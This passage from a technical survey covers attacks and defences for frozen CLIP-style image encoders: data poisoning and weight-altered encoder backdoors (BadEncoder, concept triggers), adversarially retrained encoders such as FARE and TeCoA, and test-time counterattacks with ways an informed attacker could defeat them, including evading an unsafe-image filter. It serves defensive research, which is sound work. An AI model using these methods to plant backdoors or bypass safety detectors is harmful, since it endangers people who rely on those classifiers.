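To create a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis placed the same 16×16-pixel checkerboard on many different pictures and gave them all captions about the target class. The checkerboard is the only thing these pictures reliably share, so the encoder learns to associate it with the captions. When 300 of 3 million training pictures (0.01%) were poisoned, a zero-shot head assigned the target label to new pictures with the checkerboard about 50% of the time. Poisoning did not significantly lower any model's zero-shot accuracy on clean pictures.

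At the same rate of 0.01%, an attacker would need 40,000 poisoned pictures for a collection the size of CLIP's, which has 400 million. The true number might be smaller. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pictures at 300, the backdoor worked about as well with 3 million training pictures as with 50,000, but they didn't test anything close to 400 million.

Attackers can also backdoor encoders that learn from images alone, without captions. In the attacks that *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) describes, the attacker adds the trigger to unlabelled pictures of the target class, and the encoder learns to associate the trigger with the contents of those pictures.

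### How a clean head inherits the trigger

Poisoning is an indirect way to control an encoder. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) assume an attacker who can change the weights directly and publish the altered encoder. The classifier's owner downloads it and trains the head honestly on clean pictures.

Let g be the original encoder and g′ the altered one. The attacker chooses a trigger e and a reference picture r from the target class, for example a photo of a stop sign, and collects some unlabelled pictures x. Write x ⊕ e for a picture with the trigger added and s for the similarity of two feature vectors. The attack adjusts g′ to maximise

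$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(g'(x\oplus e),\,g'(r))\big]+\lambda_1\,s(g'(r),\,g(r))+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(g'(x),\,g(x))\big]$$

The first term moves the features of every picture with the trigger towards those of the stop sign. The second keeps the stop sign's features where they were, and the third does the same for ordinary pictures. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

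The backdoor then reaches the finished classifier as follows:

1. The owner downloads g′ and computes features for a clean set of labelled traffic signs. These features are almost the same as the original encoder's.
2. The owner trains W on them. Because the set includes normal stop signs, W learns to give the label "stop" to features like those of r.
3. The attacker adds e to a picture of another sign, and g′ turns it into features close to g′(r).
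4. W gives those features the label "stop", as it was trained to do.

With a linear head, the last step is certain to work if the distance between g′(x ⊕ e) and g′(r) is smaller than the normalised margin of r, by the flip condition derived earlier. The attacker needs no access to W or its training data. Training a new head on the same encoder doesn't remove the backdoor, because the new head will also learn where stop signs lie in feature space. The backdoor may also affect a head for an unrelated task, where triggered pictures would tend to get the same label as each other, though not one the attacker chose.

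Jia and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR-10, added a backdoor to it, and trained a traffic-sign classifier on its features. The attack succeeded 99% of the time. In most of their tests, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. They also report high success rates on OpenAI's CLIP encoder.

A linear classifier is less certain to inherit a backdoor that comes from poisoned captions. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work with the zero-shot head but not with a trained linear head on the same encoder. They don't explain the difference. The poisoned captions may pull the features of triggered pictures towards the text vectors that a zero-shot head uses as its weights, but not necessarily towards the features of real photographs of the class. BadEncoder instead pulls them towards the features of a real photograph, to which a trained head will have learned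 to assign the label.

In Carlini and Terzis's experiment, the features of pictures with the backdoor trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with each other, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pictures. They formed a clear cluster rather than a single point, and the cluster was wide enough that a class boundary could pass through it.

### Using an ordinary object as the trigger

Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C2 Attack*, use a concept that already appears in some pictures, such as water, as the trigger instead of adding a patch. They score each training picture for the concept and change the labels of the top-scoring 1% to the target class, leaving the pictures unchanged.

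In this attack, the attacker controls the training and fine-tunes CLIP's encoder and the head together. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 with the ten concepts reported, and 90–94% on Tiny-ImageNet. One CIFAR-10 result is less impressive because the trigger concept and the target class were both "airplane". The others used concepts such as "oven" and "clock".

Hu and colleagues' results don't carry over directly to a frozen encoder. The attack's success rate was close to 100% when training changed more than the last six layers of the encoder, and lower when it changed fewer. They tested the head that the attacker had trained, so they don't show whether a clean head trained later on the altered encoder would inherit the backdoor.

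### What the attacker controls and what the owner can check

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the owner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | The pixel values of the input, plus a copy of the encoder or a good substitute | Robust accuracy and feature displacement within a chosen budget |
| Written words | Something visible in the scene | Whether inputs contain text, and accuracy on pictures with misleading words |
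| Poisoned training data | Some of the pictures or captions used in pre-training, and later the input | The training data, if it is available |
| Altered encoder | The file that the owner downloads, and later the input | Whether the file matches the original publisher's |

The adversarial sensitivity score covers only small changes to each pixel value, so a low score isn't evidence of safety from written words or backdoor triggers. The owner knows what to test for written words, but a backdoor is harder to find because the owner doesn't know the trigger and the classifier behaves normally without it.

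Comparing the encoder's checksum (a short code computed from the file) with the original publisher's will reveal changes by a third party, but not a backdoor that was already in the official version, whether from the publisher or from poisoned data. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't inspect it. Poisoned examples can be hard to spot even with access to the data. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that training loss falls at a similar rate on poisoned and clean examples, and that the poisoned examples' features mix with those of the target class.

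Automatic detectors have missed some of these backdoors. Jia and colleagues tried two on classifiers built on their altered encoders, and neither identified the backdoor. Hu and colleagues tried two others, designed for encoders, that search for a small trigger patch. Both failed to detect a backdoor triggered by a concept.

Freezing the encoder also rules out further fine-tuning, which can defend against some backdoor attacks. Hu and colleagues tested seven earlier backdoor attacks on CLIP classifiers, and each initially succeeded at least 87% of the time. A defence based on further fine-tuning reduced this to 1.3% or less, although their own attack still succeeded 83–94% of the time.

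## Encoders retrained to resist attack, and what a head inherits from them

Adversarially training only the head gives a classifier on ordinary features almost no robust accuracy. The alternative is to retrain the encoder once on general images, freeze it again and use it for every task. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained CLIP's ViT-L/14 with two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train the original model.

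### Matching attacked images to their class

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA). It keeps the text encoder ψ fixed, so every ImageNet class keeps its text vector. For each training image x of class y, PGD looks for the altered image z that most reduces the probability of the correct class. Training then adjusts the image encoder φ to raise that probability again:

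$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{\tau\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\tau\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}\right]$$

Mao and colleagues keep the head fixed and retrain the encoder, which is the reverse of linear probing. They report that robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the loss. It uses only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, so training can distort how images relate to any other text. It also doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector, so training could rescale each image's features by a different positive number. Rescaling wouldn't change a zero-shot head's predictions, but it could change those of a trained head that adds a constant to each score.

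### Keeping the features where they were

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. With φ₀ for the original encoder, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)],\qquad L(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The unaltered image is one of the permitted choices of z, so a small loss also keeps the new encoder's clean features close to the original ones. By the triangle inequality,

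$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2+\|\phi_0(x)-\phi(x)\|_2\le 2\sqrt{L(x)}$$

The left-hand side is the feature displacement. FARE's loss therefore limits the adversarial sensitivity score, which in turn limits how much an attack can raise the loss of any linear head on the encoder.

For the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original CLIP's clean features was 47.6 without an attack and 81.9 under an attack at 4/255. The square roots of these values add up to about 16. By the triangle inequality, this is the most the attack could have moved the FARE encoder's own features in root-mean-square distance, and it is about half the displacement for the original encoder.

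For TeCoA trained at the same budget, the two figures were 292.7 and 335.0. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that FARE's features are the most stable, but these distances don't establish that, because TeCoA's features were already far from the original ones before the attack, and the attack could have moved them anywhere from about 1 to 35. The figures do show that TeCoA's features no longer match CLIP's.

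That matters to an owner who wants to replace the encoder but keep an existing head W. By the flip condition, the new classifier gives the attacked image z the same label that the old one gave the clean image x if the distance between φ(z) and φ₀(x) is smaller than the old classifier's normalised margin. That distance can't exceed √L(x), so a small enough FARE loss guarantees the same label despite both the new encoder and the attack. This applies to heads that use CLIP's final output vector, because the loss constrains that vector.

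FARE also seems to preserve features earlier in the network. The vision-language model LLaVA takes its input from the encoder's second-to-last layer. When its encoder was replaced with one trained at 2/255 and its other parts were left unchanged, its score for captioning photographs fell from 115.5 to 109.9 with FARE and to 98.4 with TeCoA.

In practice, the features still move too far for the flip condition to guarantee much. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) measured the distance between a FARE encoder's normalised features under attack and the original clean ones on 15 datasets. The root-mean-square distance was 0.44, six times the 0.073 margin in the earlier example of a confident zero-shot prediction. Even so, about 40% of the original classifier's correct predictions survived the attack, presumably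 because much of the displacement doesn't favour any other class.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The next table shows Schlarmann and colleagues' results for ViT-L/14 with a zero-shot head, grouped by image type. The budgets are those used in training.

| Clean images | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 80.2% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 70.4% |
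| Everyday objects (4 datasets) | 87.2% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet classes as artworks and sketches (2) | 73.8% | 69.3% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| Models of car and aircraft, species of flower, breeds of pet (4) | 70.5% | 49.0% | 64.7% | 41.1% | 57.8% |
| Textures (1) | 55.2% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 38.0% | 43.8% |
| Satellite images (1) | 62.6% | 26.1% | 25.4% | 22.5% | 18.3% |

When tested only on ImageNet, TeCoA seems to lose no accuracy, because it trains on that dataset's labels. It loses much more on tasks with closely related classes, such as telling car models apart. FARE avoids most of that loss, but not on satellite images, where it does slightly worse than TeCoA. Both methods trained only on ImageNet, so FARE was not trained to keep its features close to the original ones on images that look very different from ImageNet's. A head trained on the new features might recover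 some of the lost accuracy, since it doesn't need them to line up with CLIP's text vectors.

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on clean images as well as under attack. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used encoders to predict which of two images people would judge more similar to a third. A convolutional CLIP encoder was right 87.2% of the time on clean images and 0% under an attack at 4/255. FARE training raised these figures to 90.6% and 74.3%, and TeCoA training raised them to 92.3% and 81.9%. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean nothing to people, which would help on a task defined by human judgement.

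### Robust accuracy at different budgets

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked each retrained encoder directly, using two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks with 100 steps each. The table shows their results for ViT-L/14 with a zero-shot head. "Others" is the average over 13 datasets.

| Training | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
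| None | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 62.3% | 37.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 46.1% | 16.6% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 60.6% | 44.3% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% |

Training FARE at the larger budget lowers clean accuracy on the other datasets by 6 points and raises accuracy under attacks at 4/255 by 12 points. When the attack exceeds the training budget, FARE loses accuracy faster than TeCoA. On the smaller ViT-B/32, both methods, trained at 1/255, had about 38% robust accuracy at that budget. At 4/255, TeCoA's accuracy fell to 9.6% and FARE's to 2.9%.

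PCAM, the two-class set of tissue images, makes the averages slightly misleading. On it, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% at both attack budgets. The attack made no difference because the classifier was already at chance, probably from giving nearly every image the same label. Without PCAM, FARE's small lead over TeCoA at 4/255 disappears (31.0% against 30.9%), though FARE still leads by about 4 points at 2/255.

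### Attacks copied from the original encoder

Accuracy can also barely change because the attack targeted a different model from the one being tested. Schlarmann and colleagues' captioning tests show how large this effect is. They computed adversarial images at 4/255 against LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, then reused them on LLaVA with each retrained encoder. They also attacked each retrained version directly. The figures are caption scores, where higher is better.

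| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Images copied from the original | Attack on this encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 105.7 | 30.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 115.5 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 95.7 | 35.3 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

The copied images do not appear to lower the score. They score above the clean images because the clean test used more pictures. An attack on the encoder in use cuts the score by more than half. Replacing a public encoder therefore protects against images already prepared for the old one. But the robust encoders are public too, so an attacker who suspects the change can download the new one and prepare new images for it.

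### Later training methods

Most later methods are designed to keep more of what CLIP learned in its original training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, added to TeCoA a penalty for differences between the new encoder's class probabilities and the original CLIP's. Later papers list this method as PMG-AFT in their tables.

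Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, replaced the short class templates with detailed descriptions of the training images. Their method, QT-AFT, combines these descriptions with FARE-style feature matching. In Cui and colleagues' tests, it performed almost the same as FARE on classification but was better at finding the right photograph for a caption. On the Flickr30k dataset, after training on captioned images, QT-AFT ranked the right photograph first 44.8% of the time under attack, compared with 39.3% for FARE.

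AdvFLYP follows CLIP's own training recipe instead. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one million image–text pairs from the web in place of CLIP's unreleased data. For each batch, they altered all the images together to raise CLIP's contrastive loss, then trained the image encoder to lower it. The full version also penalises changes in features and in predictions. With ViT-B/32 and a zero-shot head, it reached 55.8% on clean images and 37.7% under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over 14 datasets, compared with 51.4% and 32.2% for TeCoA.

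Xing and colleagues also report only 21.0% robust accuracy for FARE, which would give AdvFLYP a 17-point lead. But Schlarmann and colleagues measured 38.0% for FARE with the same architecture and budget, and Cui and colleagues measured 38.7%, on overlapping sets of data. Xing and colleagues' version of FARE was probably poorly trained. When Cui and colleagues trained all the methods on the same captioned images and attacked at 2/255, AdvFLYP had 29.0% robust accuracy, above TeCoA (25.9%) and slightly below FARE (30.1%).

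Increasing AdvFLYP's training data from 100,000 pairs to a million raised robust accuracy from 31.8% to 37.7% and clean accuracy from 53.7% to 55.8%. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) goes further, training its ΔCLIP model on attacked images from the start of pre-training, on web-scale data. It argues that a short retraining afterwards lowers clean accuracy too much. However, nothing in this training makes the new encoder place features where the original CLIP does, so someone with an existing classifier would have to train a new head.

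Cui and colleagues' own method, TRAG, refines FARE's idea of keeping features in place. Let Δr be the difference between the new encoder's normalised features for the attacked image and the original's for the clean one. Matching features penalises the length of Δr equally in every direction, and matching predictions penalises it only along differences between known class names. TRAG uses the penalty

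$$\Delta r^{\top} M_x\,\Delta r$$

where the matrix $M_x$ gives more weight to directions in which text vectors move when the text encoder's input changes slightly. Such directions are likely to matter for classes that training never mentioned.

The table shows Cui and colleagues' comparison with zero-shot heads on 16 datasets. They used a perturbation limit of 2/255 for both training and attack, and ran two gradient attacks from AutoAttack on each retrained encoder.

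| Method | ViT-B/32, clean | ViT-B/32, robust | ViT-L/14, clean | ViT-L/14, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.2% | 26.3% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.1% | 32.0% | 63.9% | 43.4% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.3% | 69.1% | 45.0% |
| QT-AFT | 56.1% | 29.9% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| AGFT | 56.4% | 33.6% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
| TRAG | 59.6% | 35.1% | 70.8% | 49.5% |

Cui and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also developed AGFT, which trains on the original CLIP's class probabilities instead of fixed labels, so the two most robust methods in the comparison are their own. Little of TRAG's lead over FARE comes from how it weights directions. When they replaced their penalty with plain feature matching and kept the rest of their training procedure, including TeCoA's loss, the ViT-B/32 encoder still reached 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy.

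The choice of encoder mattered more than most of the changes in method. Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raised robust accuracy by 11 to 16 points, although size had made no difference to undefended CLIP. Cui and colleagues retrained a SigLIP ViT-B/16 encoder with TRAG on captioned images. It reached 70.7% clean and 43.8% robust accuracy, compared with 61.8% and 35.1% for a CLIP encoder of the same size.

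Robust accuracy still depends heavily on the attack budget. For TRAG on ViT-B/32, it fell from 44.4% at 1/255 to 22.2% at 4/255, even though training was matched to the attack each time. Clean accuracy also fell, from 63.7% to 54.6%.

Such figures can be uncertain, and those for TGA-ZSR, another method in these comparisons, conflict so much that its robustness is unknown. TGA-ZSR trains the encoder to keep the original CLIP's attention to the parts of an image that match the text. Xing and colleagues measured 37.9% under PGD at 1/255 but 0.07% under AutoAttack, whereas Cui and colleagues measured 29.3% at the larger budget of 2/255. Cui and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so they may have left out an attack that succeeds. Alternatively, Xing and colleagues may have tested the wrong weights, since undefended CLIP scored almost the same (0.05%).

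### Trained heads on robust features

A high zero-shot score doesn't guarantee that an encoder suits a trained head. AGFT's zero-shot robustness is among the best, but Cui and colleagues found that its features under attack lay further from the original CLIP's than those of TeCoA or FARE (the average squared distances were 0.61 for AGFT, 0.48 for TeCoA and 0.19 for FARE). Someone keeping a head trained on the original CLIP would do better with FARE. Someone who can retrain the head needs features that are stable and separate the classes well, even if they lie far from the original CLIP's.

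Results from other encoders are mixed. Linear heads inherited substantial robustness from Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 encoder, but heads on Kowalczuk and colleagues' retrained DINO encoder failed once the attack used the head's gradient. FARE also trains against attacks on the features, so testing a trained head on a FARE encoder requires an attack that includes the head.

Unsafe-image detectors provide a partial test on CLIP. LAION filters its image collections with a small trained head on ordinary CLIP features. Croce and colleagues found that a white-box attack made this detector miss every unsafe image. The detector still caught 28.2% of them under a gray-box attack at 8/255 that moved their features towards those of 16 safe images.

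They then tried a simpler classifier that gives each picture the label of the most similar image in a labelled collection. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, it caught 99.4% of unsafe images before the gray-box attack and 4.2% after. With a FARE encoder, it caught 98.4% before and 82.8% after, even though the attack used twice the training budget. Because the classification rule was the same, the improvement must come from the encoder. However, the attack did not use the labelled collection. It also made the FARE version flag many harmless images as unsafe, reducing accuracy on safe images from 92.2% to 56.4%.

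Croce and colleagues also trained the encoders further on the image-similarity task, using low-rank updates and only clean images. This raised the convolutional FARE encoder's robust accuracy from 74.3% to 85.6%. Hua and colleagues found that a robust Swin encoder lost much of its robustness after similar training, so the effect on robustness evidently depends on the task. Croce and colleagues suspect that their task was easy enough for the encoder to rely on a few features that were already robust.

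### Robust features for detecting generated images

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, tested a trained linear head directly. They took UnivFD, a detector with a single linear layer on frozen ViT-L/14 features, and replaced its encoder with FARE versions trained at 2/255 and 4/255. They then trained a new head on the original data, without adversarial examples.

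All the attacks had a budget of 8/255. The ensemble attack used the gradients of several other detectors, and the diverse-input attack also resized or otherwise transformed the image at each step to make the perturbation transfer better. The first four columns give AUROC, and the last two give the share of generated images caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of real ones.

| Frozen encoder | Clean | PGD | Ensemble | Diverse input | Caught, clean | Caught, diverse input |
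|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.914 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 0.883 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.605 | 62.4% | 16.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 0.844 | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.722 | 54.4% | 29.7% |

Changing the encoder defeats attacks that ruin the original detector, though performance on clean images drops modestly. The more robust version still misses about 70% of generated images under the strongest attack. For that attack, the paper's text gives AUROCs of 0.689 and 0.757 for the two robust detectors, but its detailed results give 0.605 and 0.722.

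A bigger doubt is whether the attacks targeted the new encoders. Mavali and colleagues describe them as the same attacks as in their earlier experiments, which suggests that they reused adversarial images made for the original detectors. The results also suggest this. The encoder trained at 2/255 lost more than two-thirds of its zero-shot accuracy when Schlarmann and colleagues attacked it directly at 4/255, but in Mavali and colleagues' experiment, PGD at twice that budget reduces AUROC only from 0.883 to 0.723. Mavali and colleagues present the experiment as a preliminary demonstration.

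*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) also applied FARE's loss to a detector, built on a larger ViT-H encoder, and reports much better performance on attacked images with only a small drop on clean ones. The most informative test of either detector would be a white-box attack through both the robust encoder and its trained head, at 1/255 and 2/255 as well as 8/255.

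## Defences that leave the encoder frozen

Adversarial training of the head alone barely improves robustness, and retraining the encoder changes the features that existing heads rely on. To avoid both problems, an owner can process each image before it reaches the encoder, check its features for signs of an attack, or build the head on another kind of frozen network. Papers on these defences often report better results than those for retrained encoders, but nearly all of the results come from attacks that were not designed to counter the defence.

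### Attacking the image a second time

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* introduced the test-time counterattack, or TTC. When an image x arrives, the owner doesn't know whether someone has altered it, and searches for a further change that moves its features as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2$$

In this defence, the owner runs the same displacement attack that an attacker without the head would use. If the attacker has pushed the features to a wrong place, moving them away from it may bring them back towards the correct class, although nothing in the formula specifically directs them there.

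The same treatment can damage a clean image, so TTC first adds random noise r of up to 4/255 and measures how far the features drift:

$$\frac{\|g(x+r)-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x)\|_2}$$

Test-time counterattack (TTC) relies on the finding that the CLIP features of attacked images drift less than those of clean images under weak noise, though more under strong noise. Its developers call this false stability. TTC adds weak noise to an image and measures the drift. If the drift is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies it with the noise still on it. Otherwise it takes a few gradient steps and combines the resulting changes to the image, giving the later ones more weight.

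With an attack budget of 1/255, TTC raised CLIP's average accuracy on attacked images from 2.7% to 39.2%. TTC's noise alone, without gradient steps, reached only 3.9%. Averaging predictions over nine flipped and cropped copies of the image reached 33.3%, which suggests that ordinary image processing can disrupt an attack that wasn't designed to account for it.

TTC also requires the owner to guess the attack's strength. The researchers used two steps against attacks at 1/255 and five at 4/255. On clean ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five.

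### Giving the counterattack a direction

Jiang and colleagues argue that TTC searches too narrow a set of directions. Their method, DOC, adds a random component at right angles to the gradient. With q for the normalised gradient and $r_\perp$ for the random component, each step follows

$$d=q+\lambda\, r_\perp$$

averaged with the directions of earlier steps. DOC also measures drift over several noisy copies instead of one and adjusts the strength of the counterattack gradually. The paper's text describes a low drift score as a sign of a clean image, but its formula counterattacks low-scoring images most strongly, as false stability would suggest.

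Nie and colleagues instead use a blurred copy of the image as a guide. Their method, contrastive spectral rectification (CSR), removes the fine detail from x to make $x_{low}$ and compares the two feature vectors. If their cosine is at least 0.85, CSR leaves the image alone. Otherwise it takes three gradient steps, within a budget of 4/255, to increase

$$\cos\big(g(x+\delta),g(x_{low})\big)-\cos\big(g(x+\delta),g(x)\big)$$

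The first term pulls the features towards the blurred copy, on the theory that blurring removes most of the attack. The second pushes them away from their current position, much as TTC does. In a test on general datasets, the first term alone gave 51.6% accuracy, the second alone 44.7% and the two together 69.8%.

Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of zero-shot heads on clean images, then on images attacked with ten steps of PGD, averaged over 16 datasets. In every row, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence.

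| Defence | Attack budget | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 1/255 | 61.5% / 2.7% | 59.8% / 39.2% |
| TTC | 4/255 | 61.5% / 0.1% | 56.0% / 20.6% |
| DOC | 4/255 | 61.5% / 0.1% | 58.3% / 31.0% |
| CSR, on ViT-B/16 | 1/255 | 63.6% / 1.0% | 62.9% / 58.1% |

In Nie and colleagues' timings, CLIP alone took 3.4 milliseconds per image and TTC took about 35. CSR took 4.2 milliseconds on clean images, most of which pass its check, and 26 on attacked ones.

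TTC, DOC and CSR use only image features, so an owner could put any of them in front of a trained linear head after resetting the thresholds for the features the head uses. Their papers tested them on zero-shot heads.

Other defences need text. In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) project the image's features onto the space spanned by the main directions of the class descriptions. They then compare several crops of the image with several descriptions of each class using optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. On ImageNet, apparently at 1/255, this gave 50.0% accuracy on attacked images and 62.8% on clean ones, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for TTC.

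The projection can't be the whole explanation. Let P be the projection and w a class vector that lies in the space. Then

$$w\cdot Px = w\cdot x$$

so if the space contains every class vector, projecting an image leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. Any gain must come from leaving out some directions or from comparing several crops and descriptions. A trained head has no class descriptions to compare with, so the method doesn't carry over directly. The same is true of R-TPT, which adjusts the text prompts for each image. In Nie and colleagues' tests it reached 51.2% at 1/255 but took 176 milliseconds per image.

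Zhu and colleagues define their attack on a standard classification loss, and their figures for undefended CLIP match those in the TTC paper. The attacker probably didn't account for the projection or the matching. Switching from PGD to the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the method's accuracy on pet breeds from 77.2% to 63.2%.

### Accuracy that rises under attack

Some of CSR's accuracies on attacked images are higher than its accuracies on clean ones. These can't be true robust accuracies, which never exceed clean accuracy because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. On photographs of aircraft models, the defended classifier was right on 22.7% of clean images and 31.2% of attacked ones. On a dataset for identifying which country a photo comes from, the figures were 16.6% and 22.9%.

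The likely reason is that the attacked image contains information about the correct label. PGD uses that label to choose its changes, even for images that the classifier already gets wrong. It pushes the features away from the correct class, and a defence that reverses the push can move them closer to that class than they were before the attack. Nie and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that attacked images contain information about the direction of the decision boundary.

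Their tests with other attacks fit this account. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR kept 60.1% accuracy when the attack moved features away from the correct class's text vector, 47.6% when it displaced the features without using a label, and 45.0% when it aimed for a chosen wrong class. All three attacks reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to zero, so the differences come from how CSR responds to them.

The comparison with retrained encoders is also unreliable. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a FARE encoder's accuracy on general datasets fell only from 66.6% to 65.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255. FARE's developers did far more damage at that budget by attacking the encoder directly. Nie and colleagues' attacked images were probably made for the original CLIP and reused on FARE, so the results don't show that CSR is more robust than retraining.

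The papers also disagree about TTC under AutoAttack at 4/255. Nie and colleagues report at most 0.6% accuracy on any of their four groups of datasets, while Jiang and colleagues report an average of 22.0%. Differences in the encoder and the number of counterattack steps may explain part of the gap. Both figures are for an attacker who did not know about TTC.

### What an informed attacker would do

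If T is the processing, the classifier in use is f(T(x)), and an informed attacker maximises the loss of that whole system:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

A counterattack is hard for an attacker to differentiate through because T contains its own optimisation. The TTC researchers propose replacing this optimisation with a single gradient step, which the attacker can differentiate. They describe this adaptive attack in full but report no accuracy under it. They also acknowledge that adaptive attacks have defeated test-time defences on other networks, citing a 2022 evaluation by Croce, Gowal and colleagues. Nie and colleagues report no attack designed against CSR, and Jiang and colleagues' main experiments include none designed against DOC.

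An attacker who knows the defence could also exploit the checks that protect clean images. An altered image that drifts enough under noise passes TTC's check and receives only the noise, which gave almost no protection. An altered image whose features change little under blurring passes CSR's check and receives no correction. Both conditions are differentiable, so the attacker could add them to the loss.

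How often this would succeed within a small budget is an open question. Nie and colleagues found that attacks restricted to coarse patterns needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as fine patterns do at 2/255. But they also tested changes to an image's overall colours, which blurring doesn't undo, and allowed these to exceed the usual limit on each pixel value. CSR's accuracy then fell to 3.7%, close to the 2.2% of undefended CLIP.

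### Gradient masking and randomness

A defence can also appear robust because it gives the attack no useful gradient, a problem called gradient masking. For example, if the owner rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, a tiny change usually doesn't affect the result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't make progress. Adversarial images still exist within the budget, and an attack that replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation may find them.

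Randomness hides the gradient in a different way. If the defence makes random choices r, the gradient from one run suits only that run's choices, and the next run will make others. A fairer test attacks the average loss and estimates its gradient from m random draws:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(T_{r_i}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

Against a randomised defence, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. The random parts of the gradient tend to cancel, leaving the part that helps the attack regardless of what the defence draws.

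Suppose the true average gradient for a pixel is 0.01, and single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. One draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.01 and gives the correct sign 84% of the time. If every pixel is like this one, a signed step based on one draw achieves about 8% of the greatest possible effect, and a step based on 100 draws achieves about 68%.

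A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and a linear head can use its internal activations as frozen features. The owner usually adds random noise to the picture first, so the same picture gives different features each time. In a 2026 test of a classifier on such features, robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3% when the attacker averaged gradients over random draws of the noise.

More than 60% of the apparent robustness was therefore due to a weak attack, and 17.3% is still only an upper bound on robustness. Diffusion features don't require text prompts, but they replace CLIP's features, so they can't protect a head already trained on CLIP.

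TTC and DOC need the same kind of test, since both start from random noise and DOC adds more at every step. The adaptive attack in the TTC paper uses one random starting point, so it should also average over several.

### Dithering

*Dithering Defense* is unusual in testing its defence against an informed attacker. Dithering, an old printing technique, goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels, and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it hasn't reached yet. This preserves the average colour of each area while disrupting the attacker's pattern. The researchers had the best results with three to five levels, often followed by a blur, because two levels lose too much of the picture and 20 leave the attack working.

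The main tests used classifiers built on the small DINOv2 encoder, not CLIP, with photographs from Pascal VOC and a perturbation budget of 3/255. The strongest attack, SIA, averages gradients over several randomly transformed copies of the image so that its changes survive processing.

| Processing | Clean | PGD, unaware | SIA, unaware | SIA, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
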